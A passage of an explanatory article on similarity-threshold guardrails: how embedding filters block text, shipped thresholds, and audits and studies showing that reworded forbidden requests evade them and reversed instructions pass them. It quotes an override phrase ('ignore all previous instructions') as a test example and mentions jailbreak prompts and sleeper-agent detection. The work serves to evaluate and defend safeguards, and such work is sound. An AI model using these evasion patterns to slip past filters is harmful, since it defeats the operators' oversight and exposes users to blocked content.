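# Whether similarity-threshold guardrails can bound a forbidden concept

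## What is a similarity-threshold guardrail?

A guardrail is a check that runs outside an AI model, on its input text or its output, and blocks content the operator has forbidden. A similarity-threshold guardrail compares text with examples of forbidden content that the operator supplies. A separate model converts each example, and later each incoming text, into a list of numbers. The guardrail blocks any text whose numbers are within a fixed threshold of an example's.

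Vendors sell such filters mostly as features of AI gateways, programs that sit between an application and the language models it calls. They promote the filters as a way to catch rewordings that keyword lists miss. For example, a keyword rule against "ignore all previous instructions" misses "disregard everything you were told earlier", a rewording that API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the manual for one gateway, uses to test its filter. The policy is also easy to change, since adding a sentence to the list requires no training. But operators usually want to forbid a concept, and whether a list of sentences can cover it depends on how the filter compares text with them.

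### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a model called an encoder assigns to a text or an image. Developers train encoders so that inputs with related meanings receive vectors pointing in similar directions. Kong's *Embedding-based similarity matching in AI Gateway*, another vendor's manual, gives the example that "king" should be closer to "emperor" than to "otter". It also prints the whole embedding that an OpenAI encoder, set to give short vectors, returned for the opening sentence of the *Odyssey*. That embedding has twenty numbers, beginning 0.265, −0.063, −0.143, while production encoders typically return 1,536 or more. The individual numbers mean little, but an embedding becomes useful when it is compared with another from the same encoder.

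The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the tips of the vectors, also depends on their lengths. When every vector has length 1, however, the two measures rank pairs identically, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v). Some products use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so smaller numbers mean greater similarity.

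### The filter, step by step

The operator picks an encoder f and writes forbidden examples e₁, …, eₙ. The guardrail embeds the examples once and stores the vectors. When a text x arrives, the guardrail embeds it with the same encoder, computes its cosine similarity to every stored vector, and keeps the highest value as the text's score:

s(x) = max over i of cos(f(x), f(eᵢ))

A similarity-threshold guardrail blocks x if s(x) ≥ t and passes it otherwise, where s(x) is the similarity of x to the stored examples and t is the threshold. This kind of filter is a deny-list guardrail.

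Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per text, and the two stored examples had the embeddings a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Three texts arrive, with embeddings that happen to have length 3:

- The text at (1, 2, 2) has similarity 1/3 = 0.33 to a and (1.2 + 1.6)/3 = 0.93 to b. Its score is 0.93.
- The text at (2, 1, 2) has similarity 0.67 to a and 0.73 to b. Its score is 0.73.
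- The text at (2, −2, 1) has similarity 0.67 to a and −0.13 to b. Its score is 0.67.

With t = 0.8, the guardrail blocks only the text at (1, 2, 2). At 0.7 it also blocks the text at (2, 1, 2), and at 0.6 it blocks all three texts.

### The shape of the boundary

The cosine of an angle decreases as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so a similarity of at least t means an angle of at most arccos t. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees, and 0.6 to about 53. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the embeddings are points on a sphere, and the points within a fixed angle of a stored example form a spherical cap, a round patch centred on the example. A deny-list guardrail therefore blocks a union of caps, all of angular radius arccos t. The operator can add a cap by adding an example, or widen every cap by lowering t.

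A cap extends equally far from its centre in every direction, so a change of tone and a change of subject that shift an embedding by the same angle from the example have the same result. A trained classifier can learn from labelled data which directions to ignore. In a similarity-threshold guardrail, the encoder has already fixed what each direction means, and the operator controls only the centres and the radius.

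A cap with a given threshold t covers a much smaller share of the sphere in high dimensions than in three. On an ordinary sphere, a cap at t = 0.8 covers a tenth of the surface. In d dimensions the share is at most exp(−d t²/2), which for 1,536 dimensions and t = 0.47 is less than one part in 10⁷³. If texts were spread evenly over the sphere, no practical list of examples would catch a text that wasn't nearly a copy of one of them. But real encoders spread texts unevenly, and some give fairly high scores to unrelated texts, so the angle alone is a poor guide to how much text a cap contains.

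### Variants of the rule

The filter described so far compares a text with its nearest example. Gilhuly, writing for the monitoring company Arize, describes a guard of this type that by default stores ten known jailbreak prompts (texts designed to make a model drop its restrictions). It splits each incoming prompt into chunks and intervenes if any chunk is within a cosine distance of 0.2 of any example.

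A centroid filter stores the average of the example embeddings instead of the examples. This requires fewer comparisons and reduces the effect of incidental wording, but the filter can miss the examples themselves. In the worked example, the average of a and b is (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), whose similarity to each of them is 0.71. At a threshold of 0.8, a filter with only that centroid would let through exact copies of both forbidden examples.

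Keeping several centroids eases the problem. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, group harmful and benign examples into clusters and keep one centroid, or prototype, for each cluster. For a new text they measure d_h, the cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype, and d_b, the distance to the nearest benign one, and turn the pair into a harmfulness score:

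p = exp(−d_h/T) / (exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T))

The constant T controls how sharply the score reacts. The system flags the text when p reaches a cut-off τ, which is equivalent to d_b − d_h ≥ T ln(τ/(1 − τ)). At τ = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero, so the rule flags any text nearer to a harmful prototype than to a benign one, however far it is from both. The boundary therefore runs between the two sets of prototypes instead of enclosing a fixed-size region around each harmful one. Qiu and Li also retrain the encoder on labelled texts to separate the two classes, which makes their method more like a trained classifier.

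Other detectors store only a centroid of acceptable material. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) describes an earlier detector for sleeper agents, which are models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector scores a response as 1 minus the response's cosine similarity to the centroid of safe responses.

An allow-list guardrail instead passes text close to stored permitted examples and blocks the rest. Many gateways let operators combine allow and deny lists. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail* has a deny mode, an allow mode and a hybrid mode, in which a request must match at least one permitted example and no forbidden one. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* and API7 also give the deny list precedence. Geometrically, the hybrid filter passes text that falls inside at least one allow cap and outside every deny cap. API7 points out that an "ok, thanks"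 in the middle of a support conversation resembles none of the permitted examples, so the operator has to set an allow-list threshold low enough to pass the lowest-scoring message they want served.

An allow-type filter can also use the average similarity instead of the maximum. The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) retrieves passages from railway documents and rejects the query if its average similarity to them is below 0.3. It then compares the finished answer with the same kind of passages and requires an average of at least 0.5.

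Filters also differ in where they run and how much text they embed at once. Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* can run both before and after the model, using a small encoder on the operator's own machine. By default, Kong checks only the user's latest message. API7 embeds each user message separately, because a short prohibited request in a long conversation would otherwise barely affect the score. It starts with the newest message and embeds at most eight by default. It embeds the model's whole reply as a single text, so it must hold back a streamed reply until it is complete.

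A filter can also act during generation. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which the language model produces several candidates for its next token (a word or piece of a word). The system appends each candidate to the response so far, embeds the result, and computes a safety score of 1 minus the highest similarity to any listed concept, such as "violence and violent crimes". It then moves safer candidates up the ranking. If even the safest candidate scores below a cut-off, the system stops generating and gives the user a refusal. At the strictest cut-off reported, 0.8, generation stops when every candidate response has a similarity above 0.2 to some forbidden concept.

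### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

One widely distributed filter of this kind is the safety checker that screens pictures in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released publicly in 2022. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed how the checker works from its public code. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP was trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so the checker can use a phrase as the stored example for a picture.

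After the generator makes an image, CLIP turns it into a vector of 768 numbers. The checker compares this vector with 17 stored concept vectors, each the text embedding of a short phrase. The release left out the phrases to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to a passage natolambert proposed for the model's documentation in *Add safety module functionality to readme*. Rando and colleagues worked out the phrases anyway and found that all 17 concern nudity or sex. Each concept has its own hand-set threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22.

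Three further vectors represent "special care" concepts, all of them descriptions of children. A match with one of these does not block the image by itself. It makes the other 17 comparisons stricter. In the source code from Hugging Face, the company that distributes the checker, the score for concept i is

scoreᵢ = cos(image, conceptᵢ) − tᵢ + adjustment

where the adjustment is 0.01 if any special-care comparison has come out positive and 0 if none has. The checker flags the image if any of the 17 scores exceeds zero, and one version of the code then overwrites the flagged image with black. Take an image whose similarity to a concept with threshold 0.19 is 0.185. Its score is −0.005 and it passes. If the same image also matches a special-care concept, the score becomes +0.005 and the checker flags it.

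Geometrically, this is a union of 17 spherical caps with slightly different angular radii, all between 77 and 80 degrees, so each is nearly a hemisphere. The special-care adjustment widens a cap with a threshold of 0.19 by about 0.6 degrees. Its effect depends on how many images fall in the added ring. The function that computes these similarities is named "cosine_distance", so the code is easy to misread.

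### Shipped settings

Thresholds vary widely between products, as do the conventions for writing them. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* defaults to 0.65 for both lists, while the example configuration for WSO2's older gateway uses 80, as a percentage. Kong's documentation defines the threshold as a maximum cosine distance, so a higher number means a looser match, but a later passage on the same page, about caching, treats a threshold nearer 1 as stricter. The example in Kong's *Allow and deny using pgvector as a vector database* sets 0.7 for a filter on model responses. As a distance, 0.7 accepts any similarity of 0.3 or higher, but an operator who read it as a similarity would expect matches only at 0.7 or higher.

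The same kind of cut-off is used outside content filtering. Semantic Router is a library that sends each request to the best-matching topic. Its cut-off starts at 0.5 in the example in Aurelio's *Threshold Optimization*, and at 0.82 for a different encoder, described in Aurelio's *semantic_router.encoders.azure_openai*. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit that found such cut-offs unreliable, lists 0.8 for LlamaIndex's answer-grading tool and 0.95 for LangChain's redundant-document filter.

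| Filter | Setting as written | Minimum similarity | Cap radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSO2, prompt guard | 0.65, default | 0.65 | 49° |
| WSO2, older gateway | 80 percent, example | 0.80 | 37° |
| Arize guard (Gilhuly) | distance 0.2, default | 0.80 | 37° |
| Kong, response guard | distance 0.7, example | 0.30 | 73° |
| API7, deny list | 0.47, example | 0.47 | 62° |
| API7, allow list | 0.3, example | 0.30 | 73° |
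| LangChain redundancy filter (Frias) | 0.95, default | 0.95 | 18° |

API7 sets no default threshold because, it says, a similarity score is meaningful only for the encoder that produced it. Its measurements for *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* support this. On 1 September 2026, the company ran the same 250 test texts through five encoders. The highest score for an unrelated, harmless English request against an English deny list was 0.198 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.542 with Google's gemini-embedding-001. A threshold of 0.55 blocked none of the harmless test texts with the OpenAI encoder and 55% of them with Google's. A threshold of 0.19, which the Stable Diffusion checker uses when comparing pictures with phrases, would have blocked at least one unrelated request with each of the five encoders.

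A fixed default can also be too high and miss attacks. WSO2's sample configuration for its prompt guard specifies the encoder text-embedding-3-small. With that encoder, the median attack in API7's test scored 0.448, so WSO2's default threshold of 0.65 would have missed more than half of the attacks. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two companies' deny lists differ. Tuning the thresholds helps. In Aurelio's example, it lowered them from 0.5 to between 0.05 and 0.32 and raised routing accuracy from 35% to 89%, though that accuracy was measured on the same sentences used for tuning.

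A similarity score of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026) cautions that the score is not the probability that a request is malicious. Only a test on labelled texts can show how many forbidden and permitted texts lie within 53 degrees.

### Measuring the errors

Coverage and exclusion measure how well a boundary separates forbidden texts from permitted ones. Coverage is the share of forbidden texts that fall inside the boundary, and exclusion is the share of permitted texts that fall outside it. Either is easy to perfect if the other is ignored. For example, a threshold of −1 blocks every text, which gives full coverage but zero exclusion.

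Research papers mostly report the same quantities under other names. The true-positive rate is coverage as measured on a test set, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus exclusion. Balanced accuracy is the average of coverage and exclusion, so a filter that blocks everything gets 50%. Suppose that an operator scores 100 forbidden and 100 permitted texts and counts how many of each the filter would block at three thresholds (the counts are invented):

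| Threshold | Forbidden texts blocked | Permitted texts blocked | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 1 | 69.5% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 5 | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 95 | 20 | 87.5% |

FPR@95 is the share of permitted texts flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the forbidden ones, which is 20% here. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of forbidden texts caught when the filter flags one permitted text in a hundred, which is 40% here. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden text scores above a randomly chosen permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the invented counts it is about 0.93, if pairs that fall between the same two thresholds count as half. So a filter can rank texts well overall and still miss most forbidden ones at a false-alarm rate that users would tolerate.

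When API7 compared encoders, it capped the false-positive rate at 5%. For each encoder, it used the lowest threshold that blocked no more than two of 40 harmless requests. At those thresholds, text-embedding-3-small caught 35 of 75 attacks and gemini-embedding-001 caught 67.

The false-positive rate matters because forbidden requests are usually rare. In Arize's own test, from the GPT-3.5 era, the guard that Gilhuly describes caught 567 of 656 jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagged 279 of 2,000 ordinary ones, a balanced accuracy of 86%. At the same rates, if one prompt in a hundred were an attack, the guard would raise about sixteen false alarms for every attack it caught.

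### Three senses of "bound"

To say that a guardrail bounds something forbidden can mean three different things, and the evidence each requires is different.

Bounding a list means covering every text in a known set. A nearest-example filter does this automatically, because the embedding of an exact copy has similarity 1 to the stored vector, which meets any threshold. API7 confirmed scores of about 1.0 when it ran stored examples against themselves. This guarantee fails if the filter keeps only a centroid or embeds the copy together with other text.

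Bounding a source means enclosing most of what a fixed process produces, such as next month's prompts from the same users or the output of one attack program. This is a statistical claim that a random sample can support. If Arize's 656 jailbreak prompts were a random sample from a stable source, the guard's coverage of that source would be between roughly 84% and 89%, with 95% confidence. The estimate no longer applies if the source changes, for instance when attackers learn what the filter blocks.

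Bounding a concept means enclosing every possible expression of it, including sentences nobody has written yet and sentences written to evade the filter. The rule must enclose the forbidden region, which is the set of embeddings of all texts that express the disallowed concept. Every forbidden text must score at least t and every permitted text must score below t, which requires an AUROC of exactly 1 over all possible texts. No finite test set can prove that a rule meets this standard, though a single forbidden text scoring below t disproves it.

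## Does a high similarity score mean the same meaning?

A similarity threshold can bound a concept only if the score tracks meaning, but a guardrail's score measures only the angle between two embeddings. That angle usually reflects how similar the meanings are, because texts on the same subject tend to share both words and meaning. It can fail to do so when a small change in wording changes the meaning, or when a large change preserves it.

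A similarity filter might have the request "Help me forge a doctor's note" on its deny list. "Help me spot a forged doctor's note" uses nearly the same words for a harmless purpose, while "I need paperwork that looks as if a physician excused me from work" asks for the forgery in different words. If the similarity score depends more on wording than on meaning, the filter may block the harmless request and allow the forbidden one.

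### Why small edits reverse and large edits restate

People reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, for example by inserting "not" or replacing "withhold" with "administer". They keep the rest because the new instruction still concerns the same drug and patients. People who paraphrase an instruction, however, replace most of its words.

Frias measures the difference with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. "Do not share customer addresses with outside vendors" has eight distinct words. Deleting "not" reverses the instruction but keeps seven of them, an overlap of 0.88. "Keep clients' home details inside the company" gives much the same instruction as the original with an overlap of zero. In the audit's texts, overlap with the original averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

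If a tester follows this habit, every reversal stays close to the original's wording and every restatement departs from it, so the test cannot show whether the similarity score follows wording or meaning. Frias simulated such a test with nine encoder configurations on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations the AUROC was exactly 0, which means that every reversal scored as more similar to its original than any restatement did. No combination exceeded 0.04. From this test alone, a tester would conclude that embeddings rate reversed meanings as more similar than preserved ones.

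### An audit with matched wording

Frias separated the two factors with a two-by-two design. Each original sentence has four variants, which combine the same or the opposite decision with close or distant wording. These invented variants of the instruction about customer addresses show the pattern:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Do not share any customer addresses with outside vendors | Keep clients' home details inside the company |
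| Opposite decision | Do share customer addresses with outside vendors | Contractors may see where our clients live |

One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was to tell whether a rewritten instruction kept its constraint. Each task had ten originals, which gave ten pairs per cell and 80 pairs in all. The nine configurations used seven encoder models, some with more than one prefix or vector length.

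Similarity separated close from distant wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000 for every configuration. It was much worse at separating the same decision from the opposite one when wording was equal, with AUROCs from 0.440 to 0.815. The configuration that a production system used scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, about the same as guessing.

Some embeddings register reversal, but a change of wording has a larger effect on the score. In the unmatched comparison, a reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement in all 180 cases. In the matched design, which held overlap constant, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, separated complete reversals from paraphrases of equal overlap with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90.

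A guardrail also needs a threshold, and applying one loses much of the better encoders' advantage. Frias tested five thresholds found in shipped software or vendor advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) on each configuration and task. Balanced accuracy across the 90 combinations ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525, barely better than guessing. A guardrail applies the same threshold to closely and distantly worded pairs, but the best thresholds for the two differed by a median of 0.26.

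The audit next tested a deployed guard meant to catch rewrites that change an instruction. The guard passes a rewrite if its similarity to the original is at least 0.60, so it works like an allow-list with a single permitted example. It caught none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, the lowest of which scored 0.832. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and scored 0.9608.

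A higher threshold would not have helped much, because fifteen faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the middle of the range for the harmful ones. No threshold achieved a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when tuned on the test texts. The guard did worse on weakened wording and changed quantities or units than on inserted negations. Weakening "must" to "should" gave an AUROC of 0.000 on one set of texts and 0.125 on another, so the weakened instructions nearly always scored as closer to the original than the faithful rewrites did. Changes to a quantity or unit gave 0.160 and 0.067, and negations gave 0.433 and 0.442.

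Three repairs looked plausible. Frias tested each on the project's own set of rewrites and on a set from a separate session that had seen neither the earlier texts nor the code:

| Repair | Measure | Project's own set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the encoder that did best in the audit | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine similarity with word overlap | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
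| Use a model trained to detect contradiction and entailment | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The second repair failed because low word overlap with the original was a useful sign of a faithful rewrite in the project's own set, but not in the separately written set. In the project's set, overlap averaged 0.33 for faithful rewrites and about 0.65 for harmful ones. In the separately written set, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. The repair would have looked successful if it had been tested only on the first set.

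The study has only ten pairs per cell, so the 95% confidence interval for the best AUROC, 0.900, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator labelled the pairs, and Frias audited only one deployed system end to end. A single language model generated the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and the "separate" author was an isolated session, not an independent person. The results for shipped thresholds are therefore better evidence that this kind of failure exists than of how common it is.

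The audit's findings partly apply to deny lists, because both kinds of guard treat high similarity as a sign that two texts mean the same thing. The audited guard passes similar texts and a deny list blocks them, so a deny list would make the same mistakes with the opposite effect, blocking harmless reversals of a forbidden example and passing forbidden restatements of it. Its error rate in ordinary use may still be low, because most permitted requests have nothing to do with the forbidden examples. The audit concerns texts close to the boundary, which matter a great deal for bounding a concept but little for bounding a source that rarely produces them.

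### Which changes of meaning move an embedding?

Larger tests confirm that embeddings often fail to separate sentences that share their words, though how well they do depends on the kind of edit. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested 19 public encoders on 900 English pairs from PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words. Some pairs are paraphrases and others are not, as with "The nurse paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the nurse". After Deng matched word overlap between the two groups, cosine similarity distinguished them with an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.70.

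That result is worse than the best encoders achieved in the two-by-two audit, probably because the edits differ. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a text with similar words but a different meaning. A model succeeds if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the third text. Two recent embedding models almost always succeeded when the third text replaced one named entity with another, but struggled when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. A deny list may therefore distinguish requests about different substances but fail to distinguish requests that swap the victim and perpetrator of an act.

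Comparing separately computed vectors is part of the problem. Deng also put both sentences into a language model together and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at the last token. The classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.96 with most models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing the second sentence with a random one reduced the result to chance, so the classifier was using the relation between the sentences. A similarity guardrail embeds each text separately, so it never processes the two together. But processing them together isn't always enough, since several models that do this to rank search results scored only 0.55 to 0.64 on the same test.

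How often a similarity threshold fails depends on the queries the system receives. Deng built a question-answering system with 2,222 stored entries and sent it 300 queries that it should have declined. For each query, the store contained a "twin" with nearly the same words but a different meaning. With a cosine threshold, the system answered 99% of these queries, always by returning the twin. Adding a joint reader reduced the share it answered to 45%. Shared words were good evidence of shared meaning in another store, built from real duplicate questions, where cosine similarity alone ranked the right entry first for 86% of queries and separated answerable from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.985.

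Negation shows a similar split between what the embedding contains and what the score uses. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding has a similarity of 0.96 to a copy in which "may be available" becomes "may very well be available". Negating one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with lightly garbled copies of the original and found that encoders vary. Some correctly placed the negated sentence further from the original than the garbled copy, while others placed it closer. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found a similar effect in encoders trained on sound and text, where changing whether a query asks for or excludes a sound moves its embedding less than replacing one sound with another.

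The word "not" does leave a trace. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined encoders that embed pictures and text in the same space, and subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The differences pointed in broadly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. Their length was about 31% of the length of an embedding. If both embeddings have length 1, a shift of 0.31 gives a similarity of

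1 − 0.31²/2 ≈ 0.95

so "not X" would fall well inside a cap around "X" at a threshold of 0.8. A trained classifier could give extra weight to the direction of negation, which a fixed angle cannot do.

Retraining the encoder is one remedy. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes encoders on groups of LLM-generated sentences that differ in negation or hedging. But retraining for one kind of edit can make an encoder worse on other tests. When Deng fine-tuned three encoders on PAWS-X, their AUROC on that test rose to between 0.87 and 0.93. Their accuracy on a different set of duplicate questions fell, and their correlation with a standard sentence-similarity benchmark dropped from about 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61.

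### How close is the nearest safe sentence?

For a guardrail, the edits that matter are those that turn a forbidden request into a permitted one. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) studied such edits using contrast sets, groups of texts that differ slightly but fall on opposite sides of a decision. They asked GPT-4 to turn each of 939 unsafe prompts from a public collection into five safe ones by changing only a small part. One safe version of "How can I cause the most pain to a human?" was "How can I help someone in pain feel better?" They then recorded each unsafe prompt's similarity to its closest safe version.

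Two randomly chosen prompts had an average similarity of 0.09 with one encoder and 0.72 with another. Kim and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores:

normalised similarity = (cosine − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the encoder's average for random pairs. A value of 0 means no more similar than a random pair, and 1 means identical direction. The average for the nearest safe version was between 0.571 and 0.732 across eleven encoders. A safe prompt thus typically lay more than halfway from "unrelated" to "identical" on this scale.

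A guardrail applies its threshold to the raw score, and reversing the formula gives average raw scores between 0.68 and 0.91. If the unsafe prompts were the stored examples, WSO2's default threshold of 0.65 would be below the average for each of the eleven encoders. Raising the threshold would block fewer safe prompts but also miss more attacks.

The nearest safe sentence may be even closer, because GPT-4 wrote only five candidates for each prompt. But all the prompts were short, simple and in English, and results may differ for longer requests.

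Kim and colleagues compared 250 matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in ten categories, and similarity varied with how the two prompts differed. Normalised similarity was low for pairs distinguished by a figure of speech (0.36 on average) or by a word with two senses (0.42). It averaged 0.59 for pairs distinguished by context, such as asking how to steal a car and asking how to steal one in the video game GTA 4. Pairs about history averaged 0.64, such as asking why Hitler attacked Poland and asking why the attack was right. In the context and history pairs, the embeddings mostly reflect the shared subject, and the phrase that makes one request acceptable changes them little.

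Bigger encoders did somewhat better. In one family, the normalised similarity of the nearest safe prompt fell from 0.682 for the smallest model to 0.596 for the largest, which has more than forty times as many parameters. The model that scored best on a general embedding benchmark was not the best at this task, so an operator can't choose a guardrail encoder from general rankings alone.

### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

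Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that for some trained models, the training data do not determine the cosine similarities.

Their proof concerns matrix factorisation, a linear method used in recommender systems. The model gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Doubling the first coordinate of every item's vector and halving the first coordinate of every user's leaves each dot product, and therefore each prediction, the same, but changes the angles between the item vectors.

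Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has vector (3, 1). The user's dot products with the items are 4 and 2, and the cosine similarity between the items is 0. Doubling the items' first coordinate and halving the user's moves the items to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the user to (1.5, 1). The dot products are still 4 and 2, but the similarity between the items is now (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead would give −0.6. All three versions make the same predictions, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

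In matrix notation, if A and B hold the learned parameters and X holds the data, then for any invertible diagonal matrix D

X(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = XABᵀ

Steck and colleagues show that if the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of D makes the similarity between any two different items exactly 0. The vectors can be rescaled freely when training penalizes large values in the product ABᵀ, but not when it penalizes the user and item vectors separately, because rescaling would then change the total penalty. Steck and colleagues say it remains open whether separate penalties produce the best similarities.

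The theorem covers only linear models, though the authors expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a direct reply, argues that the fault lies in training on one measure and then comparing vectors with another. Many text encoders scale their vectors to length 1 during training and learn from the resulting cosines. Rescaling the coordinates would generally change those lengths, so the training rules it out. The proof has a small gap because some special arrangements, including the example's two items once scaled to length 1, can be rescaled without changing the lengths. With many items in varied positions, no such rescaling is possible.

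Bouhsine accepts the objection for models trained on raw dot products, and adds that scaling their vectors to length 1 after training doesn't solve the problem. Steck and colleagues list training on cosine similarity as a remedy, so the two sides mostly agree. For a guardrail, the argument is a reason to check how the encoder was trained, but it doesn't show that scores are arbitrary when the encoder was trained on cosine similarity.

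Such scores can still measure the wrong thing. *Anchor Divergence for Semantic Geometry in Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that even a model trained on cosines has one fixed notion of similarity, while the similarity people care about depends on context. Two pictures may share a subject but not a style, and the cosine fixes in advance how much each counts. Similarly, two requests may share a topic but differ in purpose. If the guardrail's policy is about purpose, a score that mostly reflects topic is unsuitable, even if it is well defined.

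### Do trained classifiers do better?

An operator with labelled data could train a classifier instead of relying on a fixed similarity threshold. One common kind is a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading a text. If a probe also learned to detect wording instead of harm, that would suggest the problem isn't limited to cosine similarity.

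In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of ordinary prompts, using models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same sets. The researchers then tested them on harmful prompts from other sets and on harmless versions of harmful prompts, in which GPT-4o had replaced the dangerous words but kept the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

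| Test prompts | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sets | Above 98% |
| HarmBench, an unseen harmful set | 0% to 31% |
| AdvBench, an unseen harmful set | 0.4% to 43% |
| Harmless prompts in a harmful form | 8% to 37% |
| The same harmless content, reworded | 83% to 100% |

Both failures suggest that the probes relied mainly on phrasing. They missed most harmful prompts whose phrasing differed from the training set and flagged most harmless prompts whose phrasing matched it. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts without changing what they asked, most of the false alarms disappeared. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

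Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, a much simpler method that only counts words and short word sequences. These did nearly as well on the familiar data, with most exceeding 95% accuracy. High accuracy on prompts from the training sets is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises harm.

When the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and almost all of the ordinary ones. The models could make the distinction, so the failure came from what the probes had learned to read from the activations. The training data made this likely, because each probe was trained on only one harmful and one harmless set and could use any difference between them. The harmless rewrites were also sometimes odd. For example, GPT-4o's instructions suggested replacing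 "launder money" with "lauder clothes".

Later work with better training data is more favourable. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. On prompt types left out of training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The advantage shrank on prompts from a different collection, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

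*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) likewise reports that probes beat a word-based baseline by at least ten percentage points in most of its comparisons and reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 on categories of harm left out of training. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improved detection on unseen datasets by up to about four points of AUROC by adding an instruction that asks the model to classify the input. Their probes ranked inputs about as well when the instruction named the classes only "A" and "B" as when it named malicious and benign inputs, so they do not claim that the probes detect harmfulness itself.

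These results suggest that trained classifiers can detect more than vocabulary, but a threshold set on one dataset still isn't safe to reuse on another. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same thresholds caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores overall.

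## Do forbidden texts occupy a compact region?

Even if an encoder tracked meaning closely, a similarity threshold could fail. The guardrail blocks a round region around each stored example, but the texts that express a forbidden concept may not form round regions. They could lie in a long band, or in thousands of small groups with permitted texts in between. People who discuss this shape often confuse four different properties.

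### Clustered, compact, convex and separable

Picture each text as a point on a large sheet of paper, red if it is forbidden and blue if it is permitted.

- Clustered points gather in groups that are denser than their surroundings. Three tight red knots in three corners of the sheet are clustered, although a single circle around all of them would cover most of the sheet.
- Compact points fit inside one small circle, as a single red knot does. (Topology uses the word in a different sense.)
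- A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A filled oval is convex. A crescent is not, because the line between its tips crosses the gap. A thin strip running the length of the sheet is convex but not compact.
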